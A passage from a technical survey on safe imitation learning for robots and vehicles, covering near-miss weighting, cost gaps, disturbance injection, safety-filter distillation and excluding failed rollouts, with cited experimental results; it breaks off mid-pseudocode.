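The right near-miss threshold depends on its purpose. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) selects hard test scenarios from real driving data, and one of its criteria is a time to collision below 0.4 seconds. That threshold is too low for training. At 0.4 seconds, a car closing at 15 metres per second has 6 metres left, but it needs about 22 metres to lose that speed if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It had to start braking by 1.5 seconds before the collision,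 so the training threshold must be higher than 1.5 seconds to include the decision that averts the crash.

Margins can also be a poor guide to which states matter. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms by behaviour cloning on four tasks, such as stacking cubes and hammering a nail. The arms succeeded in 48.5 per cent of trials on average when every state had equal weight, but in 2 per cent when states with the gripper near the object had more weight. A gripper has to approach its object, so closeness is not the hazard it is on a road, but the result shows how much a plausible weighting can reduce performance.

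When a supervisor watches the student, a log of interventions can replace the margin. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) sorts samples into classes and weights each class by its desired share of the data divided by its actual share. If interventions make up 5 per cent of the data and the engineer wants 50 per cent, each intervention sample gets a weight of 10. The samples just before an intervention get less weight, because they record the behaviour that made the supervisor step in.

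### The cost gap

A score that compares actions comes closer to the definition of a near miss. The *cost gap* of a state is

$$G(s) = \max_a Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,\pi^*(s)),$$

the predicted violations after the worst available action minus those after the teacher's action. It is VIPER's weight with cost in place of return. If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, then without discounting $Q_c$ is simply the probability of a collision. No action causes a crash in state A, so its gap is 0. The gap in state B is 0.3 if the teacher's action there is safe.

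A simple weight is $w(s) = 1 + kG(s)$. With $k = 30$, state A keeps a weight of 1 and state B gets 10. The engineer still has to choose $k$, but unlike a crash penalty in the reward, $k$ doesn't affect how the teacher drives. The cost gap also detects the case that a threshold on following distance missed, where the road ahead is clear but another car is alongside on the left.

The maximum becomes a problem when actions are continuous. Turning the steering wheel all the way at high speed is disastrous almost everywhere, so nearly every state would have a gap close to 1. Ciftci and colleagues therefore consider only small deviations from the demonstrated action. They train an adversary to make the task fail by adding a small disturbance to the student's action at each step, and a critic to estimate the resulting chance of failure. A state's score is the critic's estimate with the disturbance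 minus its estimate without it. These estimates are for an imperfect student driving afterwards, with the adversary still interfering, so they do not rely on a skilled teacher to rescue every mistake.

Weighting by this score raised average success in the four simulated tasks from 48.5 to 61.5 per cent. Weighting by the gap between the best action's value and the average action's, which is closer to VIPER's score, reached only 46 per cent. On a real robot arm, with 25 trials per task, success rose from 56 to 76 per cent for stacking cubes and from 56 to 88 per cent for hanging up a roll of tape. These figures measure only task completion, so they don't distinguish a dropped cube from a collision, which is a much more serious failure.

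Errors in the critic inflate the cost gap, because taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high. Suppose all five of the car's actions are equally safe, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest of the five estimates will be about 0.058 above the estimate for the teacher's action. An empty road then scores as high as a state in which one action actually carries a 5.8 per cent risk of a crash. For the power-grid controller, which has 219 actions, the false gap would be about 0.14.

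The errors may also be largest where accuracy matters most. A careful teacher's rollouts contain hardly any crashes, so a critic trained on them must extrapolate to estimate what the worst action would do. Ciftci and colleagues argue that their score is less prone to this problem because it depends on accurate estimates only near the policy's own actions. With discrete actions, an engineer could get a similar benefit by taking the maximum only over actions the student chooses with noticeable probability.

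### Lucky escapes

A teacher can get through a near miss by luck rather than by acting well. Suppose a lorry drifts towards the car's lane, the teacher holds its speed, and the lorry swerves back. If a margin threshold flags this transition and it gets a weight of 10, the student is trained more strongly to hold its speed beside a drifting lorry.

The cost gap reduces this problem because it depends on expected outcomes. Say the teacher holds its speed, which carries a crash risk of 0.5, when speeding up would carry a risk of 0.6 and braking 0.05. The gap between the teacher's action and the riskiest one is 0.1, which gives a weight of 4 with $k = 30$. That is still too much for a bad label, so the engineer also needs to compare the teacher's action with the safest one. Here, holding speed carries a risk 0.45 higher than braking, which is a good reason to withhold the extra weight.

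Ciftci and colleagues found that their score can identify such demonstrations. The average score was high for one successful run in which the robot left the cube barely balanced on the edge of its support, and low for a run that placed the cube in the centre. Because the score rises in fragile successes as well as in critical states, weighting by it alone would favour the run with the badly placed cube.

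A successful run can include steps that are not worth copying. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, link similar states from many recorded runs and estimate how many steps each state is from success. They give zero weight to any stretch of actions that moves the robot further from success, even if the run eventually succeeds. The estimate detected 92 of 100 lapses that the researchers had marked by hand in successful runs, compared with 69 for the best of four learned progress models. But it would not detect the lucky escape from the lorry, because the car kept moving towards its goal and nothing went wrong.

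### Four risk classes computed from a model

With a model of the environment, an engineer can calculate the risk of each action instead of learning it. Rieder and colleagues define the risk over the next $h$ steps, which a computer can work out backwards from the end. A state in which a violation has already happened has a risk of 1. With no steps left, every other state has a risk of 0. With $h$ steps left,

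$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1), \qquad \text{risk}(s,h) = \min_a \text{risk}(s,a,h).$$

The first equation averages over the states the action may lead to, and the second assumes that the driver then behaves as safely as possible.

Suppose a car is driving behind a lorry. If it keeps its speed, it has a probability of 0.4 of reaching a state in which even the safest driving leads to a collision with probability 0.2. Otherwise it reaches a state without risk. Keeping speed therefore has a risk of $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, while braking at once has a risk of 0.01. Rieder and colleagues used a threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.075 in one experiment, a grid world in which an agent on ice can slip into holes. Under that threshold, braking is acceptable and keeping speed is not, so the state is critical.

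Rieder and colleagues use the resulting classes to build and explain a shield, but they can also guide the choice of training weights:

| Class | Risk of the available actions | Sensible weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All at or below $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| Critical | Some at or below $\epsilon$, some above | High |
| Dangerous | All above $\epsilon$, no violation yet | High if the actions differ in risk |
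| Unsafe | A violation has already happened | 0 if the episode ends there |

The classes alone are too coarse to set the weights. A state whose two actions have risks of 0.07 and 0.08 is classed as critical, although the choice hardly matters. If braking has a risk of 0.1 and speeding up has a risk of 0.9, the state is classed as dangerous because both risks exceed the threshold, yet copying the teacher's braking there prevents many crashes. The cost gap, using the calculated risks instead of $Q_c$, is 0.01 for the first state and 0.8 for the second.

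For the three-lane highway with variable speed, the calculation took 50 seconds on a laptop, and a tree of 57 nodes could assign every state to its class. However, that model has a finite number of states, while real speeds and gaps are continuous, so an engineer would have to round them. The calculated risks would also be only as accurate as the model's assumptions about other drivers.

### Resampling and weighted losses

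Suppose a data set of 1,000 samples contains 20 near misses, each with a weight of 10, and every other sample has a weight of 1. The total weight is $20 \times 10 + 980 = 1{,}180$. The near misses make up 200 of this, so weighting raises their share of the total from 2 to 16.9 per cent.

VIPER does this by *resampling*. The alternative is to keep the data as they are and weight the *loss*:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

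where $\ell_i$ is the student's error on sample $i$. Dividing by the total keeps the average weight at one. Otherwise, heavier weights would also enlarge every training step. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), which describes a method for training robots, rescales its weights for this reason.

The two approaches behave differently when data are scarce. In 1,000 random draws with replacement, each near miss appears about 8.5 times, and about 43 per cent of the ordinary samples do not appear at all. If a tree-fitting program requires at least five samples per leaf, eight copies of one near miss are enough to create a leaf for a single event. Copies that land in both the training and validation data also make the student look better than it is. The engineer can avoid both problems by splitting the data by rollout before resampling and counting only distinct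 samples towards the minimum leaf size.

Weighting the loss avoids the copies, but it doesn't add information. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, roughly estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. It is 467 here and would fall to 44 with a weight of 100. These figures may be too high, because a one-second incident produces five nearly identical transitions, so the 20 near misses could come from only four incidents.

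### When the leaf changes its label

In a decision tree, weights affect both the labels of the leaves and the choice of splits. Suppose a leaf contains 35 training states, and the teacher keeps its speed in 30 and brakes in 5. Without weights, the leaf outputs "keep speed". If each braking state is a near miss with a weight of 10, the weighted totals are 50 for "brake" and 30 for "keep speed", so the leaf outputs "brake", as it would with any weight above 6.

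The student now brakes in all five near misses, but it also brakes needlessly in the other 30 states, so its fidelity in this leaf falls from 86 to 14 per cent. The change may still be worthwhile. If failing to brake loses 6 points on average and braking needlessly loses 0.1, the change gains 30 points and loses 3. If braking needlessly lost 2 points, the change would lose 60 points and still gain only 30.

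Braking is not always the cautious choice, either. In some of those 30 states, the teacher may have kept its speed because another car was close behind. A threshold on the gap ahead gives these states no extra weight, so the new label can replace one kind of crash with another. The cost gap does give them extra weight, because braking there leads to a collision.

Another split would avoid the conflict. Under the Gini measure, which CART commonly uses to score splits, a test that perfectly separates two labels with total weights $a$ and $b$ has a value of $2ab/(a+b)$. For this leaf, the value is 8.6 without weights and 37.5 with them, so a program that can add only a few more leaves is much more likely to split this one. If the closing speed separates the two groups, the tree brakes in the five near misses and keeps its speed in the other 30 states. The student becomes overcautious only where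 it has no splits left or the available measurements are too similar to separate the states.

A student that can match the teacher everywhere doesn't face this conflict, so weighting should make little difference. The robot experiments fit this explanation. In cube stacking, the unweighted network made larger errors in critical states than elsewhere. Weighting reduced those errors, and success rose from 68 to 91 per cent. In peg insertion, the unweighted network was already accurate in critical states, and success was 26 per cent without weighting and 25 per cent with it. Before deciding whether to weight the data, an engineer can compare the unweighted student's errors in critical states with its errors elsewhere.

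### Training only on a stressed power grid

The power-grid project stored only states above its 0.85 load threshold, which is the most extreme form of weighting because all other states get a weight of zero. The teacher controlled a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. For each of these states, the researchers stored three actions drawn from the teacher's probabilities, so one state could appear with conflicting labels. They trained a decision tree and a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 trees. They then ran each controller on 100 new episodes lasting up to three weeks, or 6,048 five-minute steps.

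| Controller | Agreement with the teacher's preferred action | Mean steps survived | Episodes lasting three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,584 | 3 |
| Teacher | – | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 |

If ending early counts as a violation, the failure rate fell from 63 per cent for the teacher to 41 per cent for each student. The forest had much lower fidelity than the tree but survived just as long, so fidelity predicted survival poorly.

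It is unclear how much of the improvement came from selecting stressed states. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* suggests that the selection let the students concentrate on decisions that matter, but it also gives two other explanations. The teacher was only partly trained and still chose at random among actions it rated similarly, whereas the students always pick one action. Trees may also suit this grid, where the settings of a few switches carry much of the useful information. The paper reports no student trained on all states, a comparison that would isolate the effect of the selection.

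The tree survived longer, but survival time doesn't capture all risky behaviour. In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its rated load. The simulator allows short overloads, but a stricter specification would count this as a violation. A student trained only on stressed states also has no examples of what to do in calm ones, so the engineer needs a separate rule for them, such as leaving the grid alone.

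### Weighting whole rollouts or single steps

A weight can apply to a single transition or to the entire rollout that contains it. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, compare the two. They had no teacher to consult and no cost labels, only 50 rollouts marked as unsafe and 200 unmarked ones, some safe and some not. From these they learned a cost estimate $\hat c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, by training it to give groups of unsafe rollouts a higher total than groups of unmarked ones. They then trained the student on the unmarked rollouts with one of two weights:

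$$w(\tau) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad w(s,a) = 1 - \hat c(s,a),$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.5.

Both formulas reduce the weight of risky behaviour, but they give a recovery very different weights. Suppose a rollout has three risky steps with an estimated cost of 0.9 each, followed by recovery steps with a cost of zero. Ignoring discounting, the whole rollout gets a weight of $\exp(-2.7/0.5)$, or 0.0045, so the recovery contributes almost nothing to training. If each transition is weighted separately, the risky steps get 0.1 and the recovery steps keep their full weight of 1. This assumes that the cost estimate distinguishes dangerous actions from dangerous places. If it rates everything near a lorry as risky, the braking that averts the crash also loses weight.

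The two schemes performed similarly on both tasks where Burnwal and colleagues compared them. Weighting transitions did slightly better for a swimming robot with a speed limit, and weighting rollouts did slightly better for a robot avoiding hazards on its way to a goal. The method trains on segments of only 5 or 10 steps, which may have narrowed the difference.

*Mining the Long Tail* (2025), which used offline reinforcement learning instead of imitation, found a clearer trade-off in a driving simulator. Weighting single time steps gave better reactive safety and comfort, while weighting whole scenarios gave better long-range planning. Preventing a near miss from becoming a crash usually requires a quick reaction, which favours weighting single time steps.

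The main SafeMIL results use weights for rollouts. The table gives the average cost per episode minus that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so lower is safer.

| Task | Unweighted cloning | SafeMIL | Best of three other weighted methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 10.2 | 60.4 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 0.9 | 25.7 |
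| Circling within boundaries | 83.4 | 39.2 | 4.8 |
| Reaching goals among hazards | 10.3 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Pressing buttons among hazards | −10.7 | −10.3 | −15.4 |

The learned weights greatly reduced the cost on the speed-limit tasks, but the navigation results were mixed. In the button task, SafeMIL's average cost was below the reference, but the worst fifth of its episodes averaged 97 above it. The worst fifth under unweighted cloning averaged 85 above the reference, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Weighting had not removed the high-cost episodes, and they were not visible in the average cost.

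### Weighting the actions within a state

A single weight per state treats every mistake there alike, which caused the dangerous leaf label in the earlier example with cars on either side. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, avoid this by weighting each action. They use the *advantage* $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the return gained or lost by taking action $a$ once instead of following the teacher. In the states that the teacher visited, the student $\hat\pi$ maximises

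$$\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \eta \sum_a \big(\hat\pi(a \mid s) - \pi^*(a \mid s)\big)^2 .$$

The first term penalises the student for each action it chooses, in proportion to the return that action would lose. The second term keeps the student's probabilities close to the teacher's, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two. The method can train on a fixed set of rollouts if the engineer has recorded the Q-values of all actions.

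Dispoto and colleagues distilled neural networks into linear policies. In a pendulum task with 100 possible forces, small errors quickly led to failure, and adding the advantage term to plain imitation raised the average return and made it vary less across six training runs. In a second task, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, small errors did little harm and plain imitation was enough. The pendulum result may have another cause. The researchers deliberately made several actions equivalent, and plain imitation has to reproduce the teacher's arbitrary choice among them, whereas the advantage term treats them as equally good.

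These experiments measured return, not violations. To use the method for safety, an engineer could replace $A(s,a)$ with $Q_c(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q_c(s,a)$, which penalises an action by the violations it adds. The critic would then have to be accurate for every action, as with the cost-sensitive tree.

### Near misses that are not in the data

Weighting can't help with situations that nobody recorded. If all 20 near misses in the data involve braking behind a slower car, raising their weight won't teach the student how to respond to a car alongside. The best teachers may leave the most situations out of the data, because a driver who always keeps a generous distance rarely has to recover from a short one, while a less accurate student may drift into those situations.

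Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit. It can emphasise important states but can't discover recoveries missing from the demonstrations. Letting the student take control, as DAgger does, adds some of the missing states, but rare ones may take a long time to appear. SAFE-GIL deliberately produces these rare states by pushing the teacher towards danger and recording how the teacher recovers.

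## Creating near misses when the data contain too few

Suppose a careful teacher always starts to brake 40 metres behind a lorry when closing at 15 metres per second. A student that reacts a second late is 25 metres away and still closing at 15 metres per second, a state that appears nowhere in the data. A person can stage recoveries from such states, but Ciftci and colleagues point out that the demonstrator then has to guess which moments will be critical. Several methods produce the missing states automatically, which also provides more near misses to weight.

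### Pushing the teacher towards danger

*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the teacher in control but adds a disturbance to each of its actions. The disturbance stands in for a mistake the student might make later. Nobody knows those mistakes in advance, so the method uses the most dangerous disturbance of a given size.

1. In state $x$, ask the teacher for its action $\pi^*(x)$.
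2. Draw a limit $\bar d$ at random between 0 and $\bar d_{\max}$.
3. Compute the disturbance $d^*(x)$, no larger than $\bar d$, that pushes hardest towards a violation.
4. Store the state with the teacher's undisturbed action, $(x, \pi^*(x))$.
5. Execute $\pi^*(x) + d^*(x)$ and return to step 1 from the new state.

Suppose the car can steer by any amount and a lorry is alongside on the right. The teacher steers straight ahead, but the disturbance turns the wheel slightly to the right and the car drifts towards the lorry. The teacher then steers left, so the data gain a near miss labelled "steer left". The disturbance itself never becomes a label. The overtaking task has five discrete actions, so a disturbance cannot be added to them. An engineer would instead have to replace some of the teacher's actions, for example with the action that has the highest $Q_c$.

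Step 3 relies on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that assigns a value $V(x)$ to every state. This is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if the controller acts as safely as possible and the disturbance does its worst. A negative value means that the worst disturbance makes a violation unavoidable. The chosen disturbance lowers $V$ as fast as it can:

$$d^*(x) = \arg\min_{|d| \le \bar d} \; \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, u^*, d),$$

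where $f$ is the rate at which the state changes and $u^*$ is the safest control.

Ciftci and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that steers around obstacles, a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway using camera images, and a real palm-sized drone, the Crazyflie. A human pilot supplied the drone's demonstrations. The researchers then flew each student five times in each of four obstacle layouts, two of them new. The student trained by behaviour cloning crashed in 11 of the 20 flights, and the SAFE-GIL student crashed in none.

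The direction of the disturbance matters. On the wheeled robot, neither random noise nor DART, an older method that adapts the noise to the student's errors, made the student safer. Random pushes largely cancel out. After 25 pushes of equal size, each randomly to the left or right, the typical net effect is about five pushes, compared with 25 if they all go the same way.

### How hard to push

The simulated tasks show the effect of raising the maximum disturbance, given here as a share of the maximum control.

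| Task | Maximum disturbance | Failure rate | Cost of the safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 20% | 19% | 2,975 |
| Wheeled robot | 40% | 11% | 3,089 |
| Wheeled robot | 60% | 7% | 3,156 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 10% | 66% | 9.5 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 30% | 63% | 12.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 50% | 11% | 14.1 |

The cost measures how well the student did the task when it stayed safe. For the aircraft, it is the mean squared distance from the centreline, which rose by almost half between the weakest and the strongest disturbance. Under the strongest disturbance, more of the training data came from the edges of the runway and less from ordinary taxiing.

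Ciftci and colleagues report that disturbances of 20 to 30 per cent gave the best balance between safety and performance. That range would not have worked well for the aircraft, which still left the runway in 63 per cent of runs with disturbances of 30 per cent. An engineer therefore has to test several disturbance limits, and each one requires new demonstrations and a new student.

### Finding the push in a simulator

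The reachability calculation needs the equations of motion and becomes impractical beyond five or six state variables. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) replace it with trial runs in a simulator. At each step, the computer simulates hundreds of random control sequences and combines the ones that stay furthest from obstacles. The disturbance then opposes the first action in the combined sequence, so it steers right if that action steers left.

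On a small car model, the shortcut's disturbances had a mean squared error of 0.19 against those from the reachability calculation. Each disturbance was either +0.5 or −0.5 radians per second, so the two methods pushed in opposite directions in about one state in five. The shortcut's data still raised the share of safe runs on a simulated Crazyflie from 41 per cent with behaviour cloning to 73 per cent. On the real drone, successful flights rose from 3 to 9 out of 12.

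When the drone student trained by behaviour cloning on undisturbed data met an obstacle, it correctly backed away but then kept flying backwards, even with a clear opening ahead. Its teacher had almost never flown backwards, so the data contained hardly any examples of how to stop flying backwards. The disturbed teacher had backed away often enough for its student to learn to turn and fly through the gap.

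These methods assume that the teacher still acts well after a disturbance pushes it off course. DAgger makes a similar assumption about the states the student reaches, and the assumption failed in a car-racing simulator. The scripted teacher steered for the nearest waypoint, which worked near its usual path but produced erratic, aggressive labels elsewhere. DAgger's student did worse than plain behaviour cloning, while the student trained with disturbances drove furthest and crashed least. Qiu and colleagues limited the disturbance to 20 per cent of the control range in this task, which probably kept the teacher close to states it could handle.

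### Asking a safety filter about invented states

A disturbed teacher still has to drive into danger. An engineer can avoid this by using a teacher that can label states no vehicle has ever been in, such as a safety filter built on a control barrier function. A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ gives each state a number that is positive where the system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. If every action keeps $h$ from falling faster than $\alpha h$ per second, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, the system can approach the edge but never cross it.

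For the overtaking car, let $h$ be the gap ahead minus 20 metres, and let $\alpha$ be 0.3. The car may close the gap at up to 15 metres per second when $h$ is 50 metres, but at only 3 metres per second when $h$ is 10 metres. The filter changes a proposed action as little as possible to satisfy this condition.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses such a filter to train robots that share a space. The filter needs the position and proposed action of every robot, and with 20 robots it takes up a third of the time available for each decision. The researchers therefore want students that work without the filter and rely on what each robot senses nearby. But the filter prevents collisions so reliably during training that the recorded data contain few near misses.

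Their remedy, *off-support safety-filter distillation*, builds 256 extra states for every training update. The mixture has three parts:

- 40 per cent are synthetic. They keep the obstacles and goals of a recorded scene but place robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other, and heading towards it.
- 30 per cent are recorded states.
- 30 per cent are recorded states with random shifts in position and, for robots with momentum, velocity.

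In each state $x$, a simple controller proposes moving towards the goal, and the filter corrects the proposal. The corrected action $y_i(x)$ is the label for robot $i$. The loss is the squared difference between this label and the student's action, as a fraction of the maximum action $u_{\max}$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \left\| \frac{\hat\pi(o_i) - y_i(x)}{u_{\max}} \right\|^2\right],$$

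where $o_i$ is what robot $i$ observes and $A$ is the set of robots still on their way. No robot executes any of these actions. A second term in the training objective imitates the safe actions in the recorded data and favours those with higher returns.

Students with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three robots. A rival method that penalises unsafe actions in the reward had collisions in up to 44 per cent of episodes in the same settings. Students that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3 per cent of episodes, but they also used a different kind of network. On real drones, 17 of 18 flights had no collisions, and the students' own commands caused the collision in the other flight.

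Gadipudi and colleagues also removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. All the students in this table trained with three robots and four obstacles.

| Training signal | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions and filter labels | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Filter labels only | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
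| Recorded actions only | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Standard reinforcement learning and filter labels | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Standard reinforcement learning only | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |

The filter labels account for most of the safety. Robots trained only on recorded actions learned to reach their goals, but with 16 robots every episode had a collision. Cutting the weight on the filter labels, relative to the recorded actions, to a fifth of its usual value raised collisions among 16 robots from 7 to 36 per cent. Doubling the usual weight reduced collisions to 1.3 per cent, and the robots still reached 99.6 per cent of their goals.

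### Do the robots ever meet these states?

For robots that can set their velocity directly, the paper proves that mistakes do not build up as they do in behaviour cloning. Let $\nu_t$ be the amount by which the student breaks the barrier condition at step $t$, and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. Then

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,h_t - \Delta t\,\nu_t .$$

The effect of an old mistake shrinks at every step. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 3 and the filter kept a margin of 0.075 metres around obstacles. A robot that starts safely therefore cannot hit an obstacle as long as $\nu_t$ stays below $3 \times 0.075 = 0.225$ metres per second.

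The training loss limits $\nu_t$ only in states like those in the mixture. The proof turns this into a limit on collisions by assuming *coverage*, meaning that the student visits no region more than $C$ times as often as the mixture samples it. Gadipudi and colleagues measured a weaker version of this condition, which compares the average squared $\nu$ in the states the student visits with the average in the mixture. In the training scenes, $C$ was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls, so the mixture was harder than the states the students visited. For pairs of robots, $C$ was as high as 8.

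The synthetic states covered near misses between a few robots but not the situations that arise in a crowd. One group of students trained with five robots and collided in 0.7 per cent of episodes in their training scenes. With 16 robots, they collided in 16.3 per cent of episodes, and the typical size of $\nu$ rose from 0.05 to 0.17 metres per second.

### Many proposed actions for one camera image

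An engineer can also create new near misses from a recorded state by changing only the proposed action. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a student that is itself a safety filter. The student receives three recent camera frames, the robot's speed and an action proposed by a separate navigation policy, and returns a corrected action. The teacher is a control barrier function filter that reads positions from a simulator.

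The researchers collected two sets of rollouts for each navigation policy in each scene. In 800 episodes, the robot executed the policy's own actions, even when these led towards a pedestrian, and the researchers stored the teacher's corrections as labels. In another 800, the robot executed the corrected actions, so the data also covered the states a filtered robot reaches. For each recorded state, the researchers then added other proposed actions, many of them on the border between acceptable and unsafe, and used the teacher to correct those too. For example, if the policy had proposed driving straight on, the data could now also include the teacher's correction for a sharp turn towards the wall. This increased the data for each scene from about 1.5 million transitions to 12 million without any more simulation.

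The teacher had information that a camera can't capture, which could have made its labels impossible for the student to learn. Yoo and colleagues therefore let it use information about a pedestrian only if the person appeared in at least one of the student's three frames. They also widened its safety margin to allow for changes in the pedestrian's speed or direction. Without the wider margin, the student hit people in 15.3 per cent of runs, compared with 10.8 per cent with it.

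Across three navigation policies and three simulated scenes, 53.0 per cent of runs were free of collisions without a filter, 86.1 per cent with the student and 91.5 per cent with its teacher. On a real robot, the student raised the number of collision-free runs from 39 to 71 out of 90, so about one run in five still had a collision.

The extra proposals explain little of this gain. Without the proposals, a student trained on data from a single navigation policy already avoided collisions in 83.6 per cent of runs, and adding them reduced this to 81.6 per cent. They helped only when the data came from all three policies, raising the rate from 83.9 to 86.1 per cent. The paper does not test either set of rollouts alone, so the value of combining unfiltered and filtered driving remains unknown.

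### Starting from difficult states

Instead of pushing a vehicle into trouble, an engineer can start it there. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, do this for students that steer by camera. The student imitates an existing controller and also trains on a safety loss. From each starting state, a verification program computes an upper and a lower bound, $\overline\sigma$ and $\underline\sigma$, on how far the vehicle could stray from the centre of its lane within $K$ steps. The loss is

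$$L_{\text{safety}} = \frac{|\overline\sigma| + |\underline\sigma|}{K-1}.$$

Training uses two pools of starting states, one of random states and one of the most difficult states found so far. After each early batch, the states with the highest safety loss move into the difficult pool, and new random states replace them. Later batches draw a fixed share from each pool. Within the difficult pool, a state's chance of selection grows exponentially with a score made up of its safety loss and an extra penalty if either bound lies outside the lane.

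A state can be difficult in this sense without being dangerous. The program's bounds are conservative, so they may be wide because the calculation is imprecise rather than because the vehicle would leave its lane. Training on such states makes the student easier to verify but may not prevent any accidents.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft taxiing, simulated driving and a small racing car in a model city. They could guarantee a higher probability of staying in the lane with it than with three earlier methods. But their training also used the safety loss and gradually lengthened the horizon $K$, and they don't report testing the difficult pool alone.

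### Requirements and risks

The methods differ most in what the engineer must already have.

| Method | Requirements | Risk while collecting data |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | A teacher that can label the student's states | The student drives and may crash |
| SAFE-GIL | Equations of motion; a teacher that can drive while disturbed | The teacher drives close to obstacles |
| Disturbances from simulated trials | A simulator; a teacher that can drive while disturbed | Crashes in the simulator |
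| Filter labels at synthetic states | Equations of motion; a filter that can label any state | None, because nothing moves |
| Camera-only filter | A realistic simulator with exact positions | Crashes in the simulator |
| Difficult starting states | Equations of motion; a program that generates camera images; a verification program | None once the sample images exist |

SAFE-GIL is the most demanding of these methods for a human teacher. The teacher has to fly a drone while software steers it towards obstacles, and Ciftci and colleagues suggest adding a safety filter during collection for emergencies the teacher cannot handle. Collecting data this way on a public road would be hard to justify.

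In return, SAFE-GIL records only states that the vehicle can reach. Synthetic states may include ones that never occur in traffic, such as a car 5 metres behind a lorry and closing at 30 metres per second. A large network can learn the right response to such a state with little effect on its other responses, but a small decision tree may use one of its few splits on it and no longer test the left-lane gap. The engineer can check for such states by running the finished student in a simulator and comparing the states it reaches with the synthetic ones.

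### When no action is safe

All of these methods can produce states in which an accident is already unavoidable. Suppose the car is 15 metres behind a lorry, closing at 15 metres per second, with cars on both sides. Even under full braking it needs about 22 metres to lose that speed, so it will hit the lorry whatever it does.

The teacher's label, "brake", is still useful here because braking reduces the impact speed from 15 to about 8.7 metres per second. But if every collision has a cost of 1, all actions have the same $Q_c$ and the cost gap is zero. The state then gets no extra weight, so the student may not learn to brake there. To train the student to reduce the damage, an engineer needs a cost that rises with impact speed.

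States in which a robot could not avoid a collision were common enough to affect Gadipudi and colleagues' measurements. Their robots travel at up to 2 metres per second and need about 0.33 metres to stop, so a robot heading towards an obstacle 0.2 metres away at full speed will hit it. In these cases, the filter is allowed to break its own condition at a penalty, and the label is the action that breaks it least. In the synthetic mixture, students trained for robots with momentum broke the condition by about 1.2 metres per second squared however closely they matched the labels, because the labels broke it too. In their training scenes, the main local-sensing students broke it by only 0.06.

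In Ma and colleagues' method, states where training cannot help can also displace useful ones. If a vehicle starts at the edge of its lane and points outwards, training cannot lower the safety loss for that start, so the start stays in the difficult pool. Enough of these starts would fill the pool and take up a fixed share of every batch. Yoo and colleagues discard samples for which the teacher's calculation found no optimal solution. This removes unreliable labels but may leave the student without guidance in those situations.

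To decide which states to leave out, the engineer should recompute the reachability value with the disturbance set to zero. The original value is calculated as if the worst disturbance will continue, so discarding every state where it is negative would remove some from which the car can still recover. For example, if a disturbance can cancel 3 of the car's 5 metres per second squared of braking, the car needs 56 metres to stop closing on the lorry. The state from the start of this section, 25 metres behind the lorry, would then be discarded, although an undisturbed car can still brake in time.

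## Excluding students and rollouts that fail

Discarding states in which a collision is already unavoidable is a mild form of *exclusion*, which means leaving failures out of data collection, training or the final choice of student. Engineers can also discard every rollout that ends in a crash, or stop using the student that crashed. These rules have very different effects on what the next student learns.

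### Four kinds of exclusion in the DAgger loop

An engineer can exclude failures at four points in DAgger:

- *Barring a student from collection* means that a student that fails too often in tests does not drive in the next round.
- *Dropping a rollout* removes every state of a rollout that contains a violation.
- *Dropping samples* removes only some of its states, such as those after the violation.
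- *Barring a student from selection* means that the engineer will not deploy it, however high its return.

The following pseudocode shows where each one belongs. It uses two limits on the failure rate, `f_collect` and `f_final`.

```
D = teacher's rollouts with their labels
driver = teacher
candidates = empty

repeat N times:
    let driver complete M rollouts
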